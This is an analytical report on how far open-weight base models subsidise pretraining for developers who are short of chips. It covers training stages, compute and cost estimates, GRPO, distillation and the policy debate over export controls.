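# Open base models as a pretraining subsidy: can developers short of chips reach near-frontier capability by building on them?

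## How a language model is built and what an open base model hands over

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its output depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Developers train such a model in stages, and the first stage, pretraining, has traditionally cost the most. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer who starts from one of these models skips pretraining and pays only for the later stages. That saving is a pretraining subsidy. The question is how close a developer with few chips can get to the best public models by training an open-weight model further, and whether it can come within a few months of them, in general or in one field.

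According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developing a leading system from scratch, without the subsidy of an open base model, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and pretraining alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and computer code, and predicts the next token at each position. When the prediction is poor, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. The resulting base model has learned facts, languages and a good deal of problem-solving, but it only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions in the same style.

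Few developers document each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, did so in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), publishing the data, the code and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) for every stage. The larger model has 32 billion parameters and was first trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. It then went through "midtraining" on 100 billion more, chosen for mathematics, code and question-answering. Each of two parallel midtraining runs added under 2 per cent more text but raised the average on a set of maths tests from 48.4 to between 65 and 67. Averaging the weights of the two runs raised the score to 69.7. A further pass on long documents lowered it to 61.4, the score of the finished base model.

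Continued pretraining applies the same kind of training to an existing model, usually with text from one domain. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) took a 7-billion-parameter coding model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek and trained it on another 500 billion tokens, more than half of them from mathematical web pages. The new base model solved 36.2 per cent of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark, compared with 33.6 per cent for Google's Minerva, a model 77 times larger. Despite the specialisation, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also rose, from 42.9 to 54.9.

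Post-training comes next and usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now from prompts paired with the answers the developer wants, often with the working written out at length. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeekMath on 776,000 such examples, and its MATH score rose from 36.2 to 46.8. Many developers then add preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the training algorithm uses a reward to determine which ones to encourage. After reinforcement learning, DeepSeekMath scored 51.7.

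Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, separates the methods by what each one teaches. Fine-tuning on examples gives a model its form, preference tuning gives it taste as a learned judge sees it, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives it judgment against a program such as a unit test. The scores of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each stage fit that division fairly well:

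| Stage, from Ettinger and colleagues | Competition maths (AIME 2025) | Following precise instructions (IFBench) | Broad knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | 37.0 | 85.3 |
| Preference tuning | 70.7 | 34.4 | 85.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.5 | 47.6 | 85.4 |
| Longer reinforcement learning | 78.1 | 68.1 | 86.4 |

The gains are on tasks whose answers a program can check. Knowledge hardly changes, and the score on PopQA, a trivia test, fell from 33.1 to 30.9. (The table starts after fine-tuning because the base model was evaluated on a different set of tests.) These results come from one model family, but they suggest that a developer who builds on an open base model should expect to keep most of its knowledge and mainly change how the model uses it.

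### Counting the compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as one multiplication. For pretraining there is a simple rule, which the European Commission (2025) gives in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds another 4.

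The Commission states the rule for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent open models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small sub-networks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic on that token, so the rule should count only the active parameters. For this reason, *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), a study of how such models scale, counts total and active parameters separately and measures the number of training tokens relative to the active ones. Its runs cover models with up to 79 billion parameters in total and at most 2.7 billion active.

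Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active, and is trained on 2 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2×10¹² = 1.2×10²³ FLOP. A dense model of the same total size would need ten times as much compute. Having fewer active parameters reduces only the arithmetic, and all 100 billion parameters still have to fit in memory. If a second developer downloads the weights and continues pretraining on 100 billion tokens of legal text, that takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹¹ = 6×10²¹ FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used in the original run.

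Converting FLOP into chip-hours requires the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that peak a real job achieves. Ettinger and colleagues report about 41 per cent utilisation for their larger model. At 40 per cent of a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the invented model takes about 83,000 chip-hours to pretrain and about 4,200 to adapt. On a cluster of 64 chips, pretraining takes 54 days and adaptation takes less than three.

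An open base model also gives the developers who build on it a less obvious benefit, which is lower running costs. For a fixed training budget, the lowest training loss comes at about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces to DeepMind's Chinchilla model of 2022. Developers now deliberately go far past that ratio, because a small model trained on extra data costs less to run than a large one trained at the ratio. Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 170 per parameter. One of the Commission's worked examples has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter. Lower running costs matter a lot in reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate every attempt in full before it can be rewarded.

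### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Much of the argument about open bases depends on this stage. The developer collects tasks that a program can mark, such as a maths problem with a known result or a piece of code with a test suite. The model makes several attempts at each task, the program marks them, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in the DeepSeekMath paper.

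Suppose the model writes eight answers to one maths problem and three are correct. The checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. GRPO then gives every answer an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the others in the group. For right-or-wrong rewards, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the advantage as the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

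- The mean is 3/8 = 0.375.
- The standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484.
- Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29.
- Each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77.

The eight advantages sum to zero. *OR Else* (2026) points out that their exact values depend on the convention for computing the standard deviation. Software that divides by seven instead of eight would give +1.21 and −0.72.

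Every token in an answer is assigned that answer's advantage. The update adjusts the weights so that the tokens of the three correct answers become more probable where they occurred, and the tokens of the five wrong answers less probable. A wrong answer may contain nine sound steps and one mistake, but the update makes all ten less probable. Only repetition over many problems separates the good steps from the bad. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, the algorithm caps the benefit from changing any token's probability in one update and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

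GRPO appeals to developers short of chips because it needs one fewer large network. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model of comparable size to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same question. In the DeepSeekMath run, Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question, from a pool of about 144,000 questions. A learned reward model scored those answers. Rewards are called "verifiable" when a plain checker does the scoring instead.

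If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. If exactly one is correct, its advantage is about +2.65, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), treats this extra weight on lopsided groups as a bias with a trade-off. Some researchers would drop the division by the standard deviation, but that weakens the signal from hard problems with only a few successes. With or without that division, the model has to solve a problem occasionally before this method can reinforce anything, so the choice of base matters, because many problems are out of reach for a weak one.

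### What the download contains

An "open" model may be a base checkpoint, a post-trained one, or both. Google published both for its small Gemma 3 model. The developers of some Olmo models and of Apertus, a Swiss family, released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, and *Represented but misread* (2026) uses these to track what changes between stages. Alibaba has not published the base for Qwen 3 32B, the model Ettinger and colleagues compare with their own. Another developer can still train a post-trained checkpoint further, but then builds on the chat style, refusals and reasoning habits that someone else trained into it.

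A base model may also have already trained on the kind of data used in post-training. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining mix, before post-training began. With the total amount of text held constant, the mix with this material averaged 50.7 on their tests of base models, compared with 48.8 for the mix without it. In maths, the scores were 48.7 and 43.1. If a developer builds on such a model and reports large gains from a little reinforcement learning, part of those gains may come from the midtraining data.

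Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, note that many open models come with the code to run them but without the training code or a documented account of the training data, and sometimes under a restrictive licence. The weights still allow a lot of research. Miller and colleagues reviewed some 550 papers that mention open models and found that 258 needed access to the weights. Continued pretraining was impossible without that access. Closed developers sell only limited fine-tuning, through their own interfaces.

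Reusing weights is different from distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, so distillation works even when those weights are secret. It can also be very cheap. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art system. They add that distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the best models.

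In practice developers mix the two. Olmo 3 borrowed no weights, but much of its fine-tuning data is reasoning generated by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill-Qwen models by fine-tuning Alibaba's weights on R1's answers. A small team that announces a strong model at a low price may have drawn on either subsidy or both.

### Who is short of compute, and who builds on whom

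Here, a compute-constrained developer has roughly a tenth or less of the compute of the leading laboratories. Start-ups, universities and most smaller states are constrained because they lack money. Firms under export controls may have the money but still be unable to buy the chips. The United States restricted sales of the most powerful training chips to China in October 2022, and Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, describe DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai as working under tighter limits than giants such as Alibaba. These three firms each put their effort into a single flagship model. Meinhardt and colleagues also link the popularity of mixtures of experts among Chinese developers to the shortage of chips.

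Apertus shows what a smaller country gives up by pretraining its own model instead of building on an open one. Its developers pretrained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, the base model scored 39.7 in maths and 23.3 in code. Qwen 2.5 32B, which is less than half the size and free to download, scored 64.7 and 48.3. Apertus's developers gained a model whose training data is more open than Qwen's, but starting from Qwen would have given them higher scores on these tests.

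In 2023 and 2024, Americans worried that open models would help rivals compete with the United States, and many Chinese laboratories did start by building on Llama, Meta's open-weight family. The direction of borrowing has since changed. By September 2025, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and 63 per cent of new derivative models there had a Chinese base. These figures are rough, since a student's experiment counts the same as a commercial product. But by 2026 American firms were also building commercial products on Chinese bases, including the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

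## Three answers to the question whether reuse can replace a chip stock

American firms that face no export controls also build on free Chinese weights, so the practice alone does not show that a developer without chips can catch up. Some policy writers and developers think an open-weight model removes most of the barrier to near-frontier performance. Others think compute still determines who reaches the frontier, because building a leading model takes far more than one pretraining run. Many people who train specialised models professionally think a small developer can match the leaders in its chosen field but will trail them in most others. Some writers combine parts of two of these positions.

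### Reuse removes most of the barrier

The argument goes like this:

1. Pretraining is the biggest fixed cost of a leading model and the main reason its developer needs so many advanced chips.
2. Strong open-weight models are free to download, and nobody can take them back once they are out.
3. Training one of them further takes few chips, little money and a small team.
4. The result performs about as well as the best closed models.
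5. So controls on chips and on closed models' weights miss the route that matters.

The best technical evidence on cost and performance comes from Thomson Reuters, the legal-information and news company. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues describe how a team of at most three dozen engineers and scientists further trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B, mainly for legal, tax and journalistic work. The team never had more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips available. The final training run took three weeks and cost under $450,000 in chip time. Alibaba's model had already been post-trained, so the team built on that work as well as the pretraining. According to the paper, the starting model was about level with the best models of November 2025, and the finished one surpasses several released between February and June 2026.

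| Scores, from Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.5-397B (starting model) | Thomson-1.0-Large | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Ten legal tests | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Nine general tests | 73.5 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
| Coding (one of the nine) | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 |

On the overall average, Thomson comes within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the comparison, but that average depends heavily on the choice of tests. Thirteen of the 24 tests cover law, tax or journalism. About a third of the total rise comes from political neutrality, where Qwen did badly. On the general tests, most of the gain comes from work with long documents, where the score rose from 53.0 to 75.3. The other eight rose by less than a point on average. The comparison also leaves out Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6,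 which were already available. These results are good evidence that reuse can reach the frontier in professional work, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in general.

Chen and colleagues put the cost of the whole project at about $40 million, including staff, outside experts, vendors and earlier experiments. That is roughly 90 times the $450,000 cost of the final run. Most of the money went on research and infrastructure they can reuse. The total is still far below the hundreds of millions of dollars that Bengio and colleagues give for a leading system built from scratch, but few universities could afford it.

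Chen and colleagues also assert that more large-scale pretraining no longer brings large improvements. The argument depends on something like this being true. If the leaders' next pretraining run produces a much better base model, a developer working from last year's open weights falls behind again, however good its post-training.

Policy writers mostly take the technical claims as given and argue about export controls. Luong (2026) wrote *Two Loops* for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. *Two Loops* says that Chinese laboratories can refine each other's base models without investing in costly pretraining, and gives as an example a model DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Qwen. It concludes that American policy "could be targeting the wrong layer of the competition". It bases this mainly on small models for factories, logistics and robots, which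 need few advanced chips. Luong accepts that the top American closed models are still slightly ahead in general ability.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further, arguing in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the gap between the United States and China narrowed despite three years of tightening chip restrictions. They name DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax, Kimi and GLM as model families at or near the frontier. But the developers of these models mostly pretrain their own bases, so their success is better evidence of what Chinese firms can do with the chips they have than of what a developer short of chips can do by building on someone else's base. Better examples of reuse are the national models of Singapore and the United Arab Emirates and a model from Rio de Janeiro's city government, all of which build on Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser give no scores for these three models.

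Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* makes a milder version of this argument. It says that export controls may delay rivals and complicate their path to the frontier, but can no longer determine who leads once developers everywhere can adapt open weights. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for ending controls that fail to achieve their aims and impose serious costs. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calls open release an "escape hatch" from controls on weights, because the American rule on exporting model weights, since withdrawn, exempted those that anyone could download.

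### Compute still decides

Anson Ho makes the fullest case for this view in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI training and spending. Ho's reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. More compute produces better models, and the leaders have about ten times as much of it as the laboratories chasing them.
2. The followers can make up for that only by using their compute more efficiently.
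3. A trick for doing so narrows the gap only if it helps followers much more than leaders. If both sides become three times as efficient, a tenfold gap is still tenfold.
4. None of the available tricks favours the followers by a factor of ten.

The tenfold figure reflects what companies spend. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. Ho then discusses three ways followers might catch up.

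Developers short of chips could invent better algorithms faster than the leaders do. Scarcity encourages this, as it did when DeepSeek came up with GRPO, and a small laboratory loses less than a large one when a risky training run fails. But testing ideas also takes compute, and laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments. Some inventions help more at larger scale, which favours whoever has more chips. The leaders also pay better, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Ho adjusts for purchasing power. Modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Ho thinks the leaders probably invent faster on balance.

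Copying is easier than inventing. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months and with little public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. But a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep advancing meanwhile. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research. Leaders can also copy, especially from laboratories that publish their work.

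Ho considers distillation the most promising of the three. It favours followers because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. The data are also easy to get. DeepSeek distilled R1 into other models with about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Ho estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens this way, from 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each.

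How much compute distillation saves is harder to say, and Ho calls the evidence patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but more than a hundredfold on the MATH benchmark. A difference that large makes Ho suspicious of estimates from single tests. For broad ability he has two rough indications:

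- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of the recipe, so Ho treats six as an upper bound.
- GPT-5 mini plausibly has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people who compared their answers preferred the larger model only about 56 per cent of the time. On some benchmarks, though, OpenAI's mini models do quite a bit worse.

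Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites Alibaba's finding that distilling large Qwen3 models into small ones took about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. In this kind of distillation, the small model learns from the probabilities the large model assigns to each token. A developer can compute these from open weights but usually can't get them in full from a closed service, so the figure may not apply to developers who train on a closed model's text.

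Distillation has limits too. Small student models lose some of the teacher's ability, and they may do well on popular benchmarks without being as good in general. Leading developers can also withhold their best models. A follower probably still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task. Ho makes what he calls a weak guess that distillation "narrows the gap several times" without closing it. If "several" means three to five, a tenfold gap shrinks to roughly two- to threefold. He thinks the savings can be much bigger for narrow skills.

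Ho doesn't expect the gap between American and Chinese laboratories to narrow much in the next two or three years, because export controls limit what Chinese firms can buy and China's own chip production will take time to grow. He quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI saying the gap may be widening. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that leading Chinese founders estimate that China is about two years behind because it is short of compute. Founders who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage, but it would be odd for them to talk down their own products without cause.

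Ho considers copied ideas and distilled outputs but not the reuse of weights. Reuse still does rather well on his test. OpenAI and Anthropic can download the same weights as anyone else, but they gain little because they already have better base models. A developer that could never have trained the downloaded model on its own chips gains a lot.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 10, and a third laboratory publishes a base that took 8 units to pretrain. If all 8 count as the follower's own, it has the equivalent of 18 units, and the gap falls from tenfold to about 5.6-fold. This counts the compute the base's developer used, which may be far more than the follower would have used for pretraining. The base also contains the results of its developer's experiments, so even 8 may be too low. But the follower still needs compute for its own post-training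 experiments, and every other follower can use the same base.

Multiplying this saving by Ho's estimate for distillation would be a mistake because his R1 example already combines the two. Its student models were Qwen models that Alibaba had pretrained. Ho measures the saving in pretraining compute, and a developer that downloads Qwen also avoids the pretraining compute that remains after that saving.

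Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the Olmo models, reaches a similar conclusion to Ho's for different reasons. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), he estimates that open models lag closed ones by about six months and expects the gap to last. He thinks distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows, because models increasingly improve through their own attempts at tasks. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, he adds that closed laboratories can learn from the people who use their coding agents at work every day, which a developer with few users can't do. After talking to most of the Chinese laboratories, he described them in Interconnects as "heavily resource limited", with no immediate way to scale up training as the big American ones do.

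This view supports stricter export controls. An essay on DeepSeek in Just Security argues that the United States should strengthen its controls because, if determined developers can do impressive work with limited compute, they could do much more with the resources of the leading American companies.

The main evidence against the compute view is how quickly open models have caught up. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that the time open models took to match the first leading closed model fell by about half from each of three periods to the next. Lambert is surprised that the closed laboratories' extra compute has not produced a growing lead. Yet Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 to Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests, and they warn that developers can train for public benchmarks.

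Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Ho asks whether followers can compete at the frontier and perhaps overtake the leaders. A developer that wants to be within a few months of the best models needs much less, and Ho could be right about who leads even if developers that build on open models stay close behind.

### Parity in a chosen domain

The people who hold this view reason roughly as follows:

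1. A model's weights can hold only so much, and a general model has to spread that capacity over every subject.
2. An open base already has most of the general ability that a specialised task requires.
3. A firm that works in a field has data, experts and users there that the leading laboratories lack.
4. With those, it can train an open model to match the leaders on its own tasks, though not on everyone else's.
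5. Many buyers need only those tasks done well and cheaply.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks argue that giving all of a model's capacity to software engineering in Cursor makes it better at that work and cheaper to run. Fireworks supplied infrastructure for training Cursor's Composer models. Composer 2 reaches frontier-level scores on public coding benchmarks, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), and its successor rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a much lower price, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

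The capacity argument explains the lower price better than it explains parity. A specialised model may well beat a general one of the same size, but a much larger general model has more capacity for everything, including software. The Thomson results don't fit the argument well either. Legal scores rose by about five points while most general scores held steady or improved, so the model gave up little to make room for law. The clearest loss was in coding, which fell from 43.9 to 39.9, and factuality fell from 76.2 to 73.7. A simpler explanation is that further training mostly improves what the developer trains for, which is enough for parity in a domain whether or not the model's capacity is used up.

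Lambert expects open models to win more and more of the repetitive work in business software, and this success to draw investment into efficient models for particular domains. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with well over 200 signatories, recommends keeping frontier-scale models for "genuine frontier problems" and using specialised ones for everything else. Many of the signatories have an interest in that division of labour because they sell chips, cloud services or products built on open weights. But firms outside the AI industry are acting on it too. Forrester's *The Market Is Finally Making Fine-Tuned Models Happen* lists models that companies have post-trained from open weights for law, insurance underwriting, marketing and Hindi. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who estimate that small models in agent systems cost a tenth to a thirtieth as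 much as frontier models.

Coding may be an unusually easy case. It was the one domain where Lambert expected open models to stay close, because public code is abundant and tests can check results automatically. Cursor's success is therefore weak evidence about fields where data are private and good answers are hard to verify. Thomson's case is better evidence there, though few developers have a legal publisher's databases and experts.

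Domains also overlap. Chen and colleagues warn that weak coding ability could hold a model back in other fields as more professional work is done through agents that operate a computer. Lambert expects closed models to dominate wherever the same user keeps bringing new kinds of problems, as an office worker does with an assistant. A developer could match the leaders at reviewing contracts and still lose a lawyer's business because the lawyer also wants help with spreadsheets.

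### What would settle the disagreement

Better evidence on six questions would help to decide between these views:

1. How much of a leader's compute does an open base replace? Ho's point that most compute goes into experiments suggests a smaller share than the first argument assumes. For open models, published parameter and token counts at least allow an estimate of what the pretraining run took.
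2. Can post-training add abilities that the base lacks? If it only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally, whoever pretrains the best open base sets a ceiling for everyone who builds on it. Researchers can give the base many attempts at each problem and check whether the trained model solves any that the base never does.
3. How much compute does post-training take, and does it need the best chips? Thomson's final run was cheap, but if competitive reinforcement learning keeps growing, the saving on pretraining will count for less. Chip-hours from several developers, including some with older or scattered hardware, would show how fast the bill is rising.
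4. Do gains in one domain carry over to others? Scores before and after training, on tests the developer did not aim at, would separate general parity from parity in a niche.
5. Will good open bases keep coming? Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models come to depend on the next release, which they don't yet have, and notes that Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its most advanced models. The thing to watch is the distance between the newest open bases and the best closed models.
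6. Do the rules count inherited compute? A regulator that counts only the training a developer adds will treat a strong model built on free weights as a small project. The legal texts can answer that, but whether chip controls slow down developers who reuse weights is a separate matter, which depends on how those developers fare when their supply of chips changes.

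## How much compute an open base model saves

Developers used roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain the largest open base models of 2026, or a few tens of millions of dollars of chip time. A developer that downloads one could save more than that, because it also avoids some of the experiments that led up to the run, or less, because a smaller model or a newer recipe might have given it the result it needs. The 10²⁵ FLOP is probably around 1 per cent of the compute used for the biggest closed models, though that figure depends on outsiders' guesses about the closed models.

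### The final pretraining run

For the final run itself, the rule of 6 × active parameters × training tokens gives a decent estimate whenever a developer publishes both numbers. To turn FLOP into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, use this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

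The table below uses their peak speed for an Nvidia H800, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and assumes 25 per cent utilisation and a price of $2 per chip-hour. It includes two models from 2024 for historical context, and Meta and DeepSeek published the chip-hours for those. All the other chip-hours, and every cost except DeepSeek-V3's, are calculated.

| Base model | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
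|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.8 million, published | $62 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 million, published | $5.3 million, published |
| GLM-4.5-Air (2025) | 12 billion | 23 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 million | $3.7 million |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 million | $6.7 million |
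| Kimi K2.5 (2026), with K2 included | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 million | $13 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 10.9 million | $22 million |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | 15.5 to 33 trillion, assumed | 1.0 to 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 11 to 23 million | $22 to $46 million |

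Some of the inputs are less certain than they look. Z.ai reported 23 trillion tokens for its GLM-4.5 family, and the table assumes that the smaller Air model, on which the start-up Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3, was trained on all of them. DeepSeek's model card gives "more than 32T" tokens for both V4 models. If V4-Pro was trained on 32 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion, its total falls by 3 per cent.

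Kimi K3 has the most total parameters of any open model in the table, and its row is the least certain because Moonshot gave no token count in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), or on the model card. The lower end of the range assumes that K3 was trained on as many tokens as Kimi K2, and the upper end assumes as many as V4-Pro. The table omits Qwen3.5, the family behind Thomson, because its token count is also uncertain. For a chart of training compute, *Limite 1B* (2026) assumes that Qwen3.5 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the number Alibaba reported for Qwen3, but notes that claims about Qwen3.5 imply a larger budget.

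The dollar figures are even less certain. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Combining the extremes gives a cost for Kimi K2 of between $3.6 million and $17 million. The $4.6 million that circulated as K2's training cost, the subject of iTiger's *Yang Zhilin Responds*, falls within that range.

Utilisation matters to a developer with few chips. The Allen Institute reported about 41 per cent for its larger Olmo 3 model, and DeepSeek-V3's published chip-hours imply about 35 per cent of the H800's peak at 16-bit precision. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records only 21 per cent in steady running on newer B300 chips, and an average of 18 per cent including warm-up after restarts. A team at 18 per cent needs more than twice as many hours as one at 41 per cent to do the same arithmetic on the same chips. The FLOP rule is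 a small source of error by comparison. It leaves out the core attention calculation, which was about 2 per cent of the total in Beam's pretraining.

Training compute is a poor guide to how good a base model is. Meta used more than ten times as much compute on Llama 3.1 405B as DeepSeek used on V3, yet DeepSeek's base model beat Meta's on most of DeepSeek's own tests. Much of the difference comes from the design, since Llama is a dense model and V3 is a mixture of experts. A developer that downloaded Llama in 2025 would have gotten a model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but training an equally good model would not have required that much compute.

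### The experiments behind the run

Before the final run, a laboratory pays for small-scale trial runs, synthetic data, failed jobs and models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated this spending at three companies. They used the research compute spending that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and an existing Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. They then estimated the compute used to train each company's released models and converted it into dollars with the formula above, allowing one quarter between the spending and a model's release.

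| Company and period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs | Total spending per dollar of final runs, derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

Final runs took between about a tenth and a quarter of the spending, but these shares are uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without them the share falls to 12.2 per cent, which is a lower bound because MiniMax's total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers rented compute but not its own hardware, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 per cent. The shares also measure dollars rather than FLOP. Experiments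 usually keep chips less busy than a final run does, so they account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

Denain and Wu also assume two different ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. The geometric midpoints are 10 per cent and about 3 per cent. Because cost is inversely proportional to utilisation, the same reinforcement learning would cost roughly three times as much under the appendix's range. The effect on the shares depends on how much reinforcement learning went into the released models, and should be smaller for 2024 models than for those of 2026.

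Of the other 77 to 90 per cent, a downloader avoids the part that went into making the base good. Moonshot, for example, had to develop a new optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) to prevent unstable training, and reports in *Kimi K2* (2025) that the run then went through all 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss. Anyone who downloads K2 benefits from those experiments without repeating them.

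But a large part of the spending goes to post-training experiments and other products, not the base model. A developer that downloads a base model still has to do its own post-training research. Thomson Reuters started from someone else's finished model, and its whole project still cost about 90 times as much as the final training run.

Some of the saving on experiments may also have to be deducted, because developers could get it from published ideas without the weights. Moonshot described the optimiser in a public report, so a rival training from scratch could use it too. Denain and Wu reason that companies that copy ideas this way should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't, and with three companies the evidence is inconclusive.

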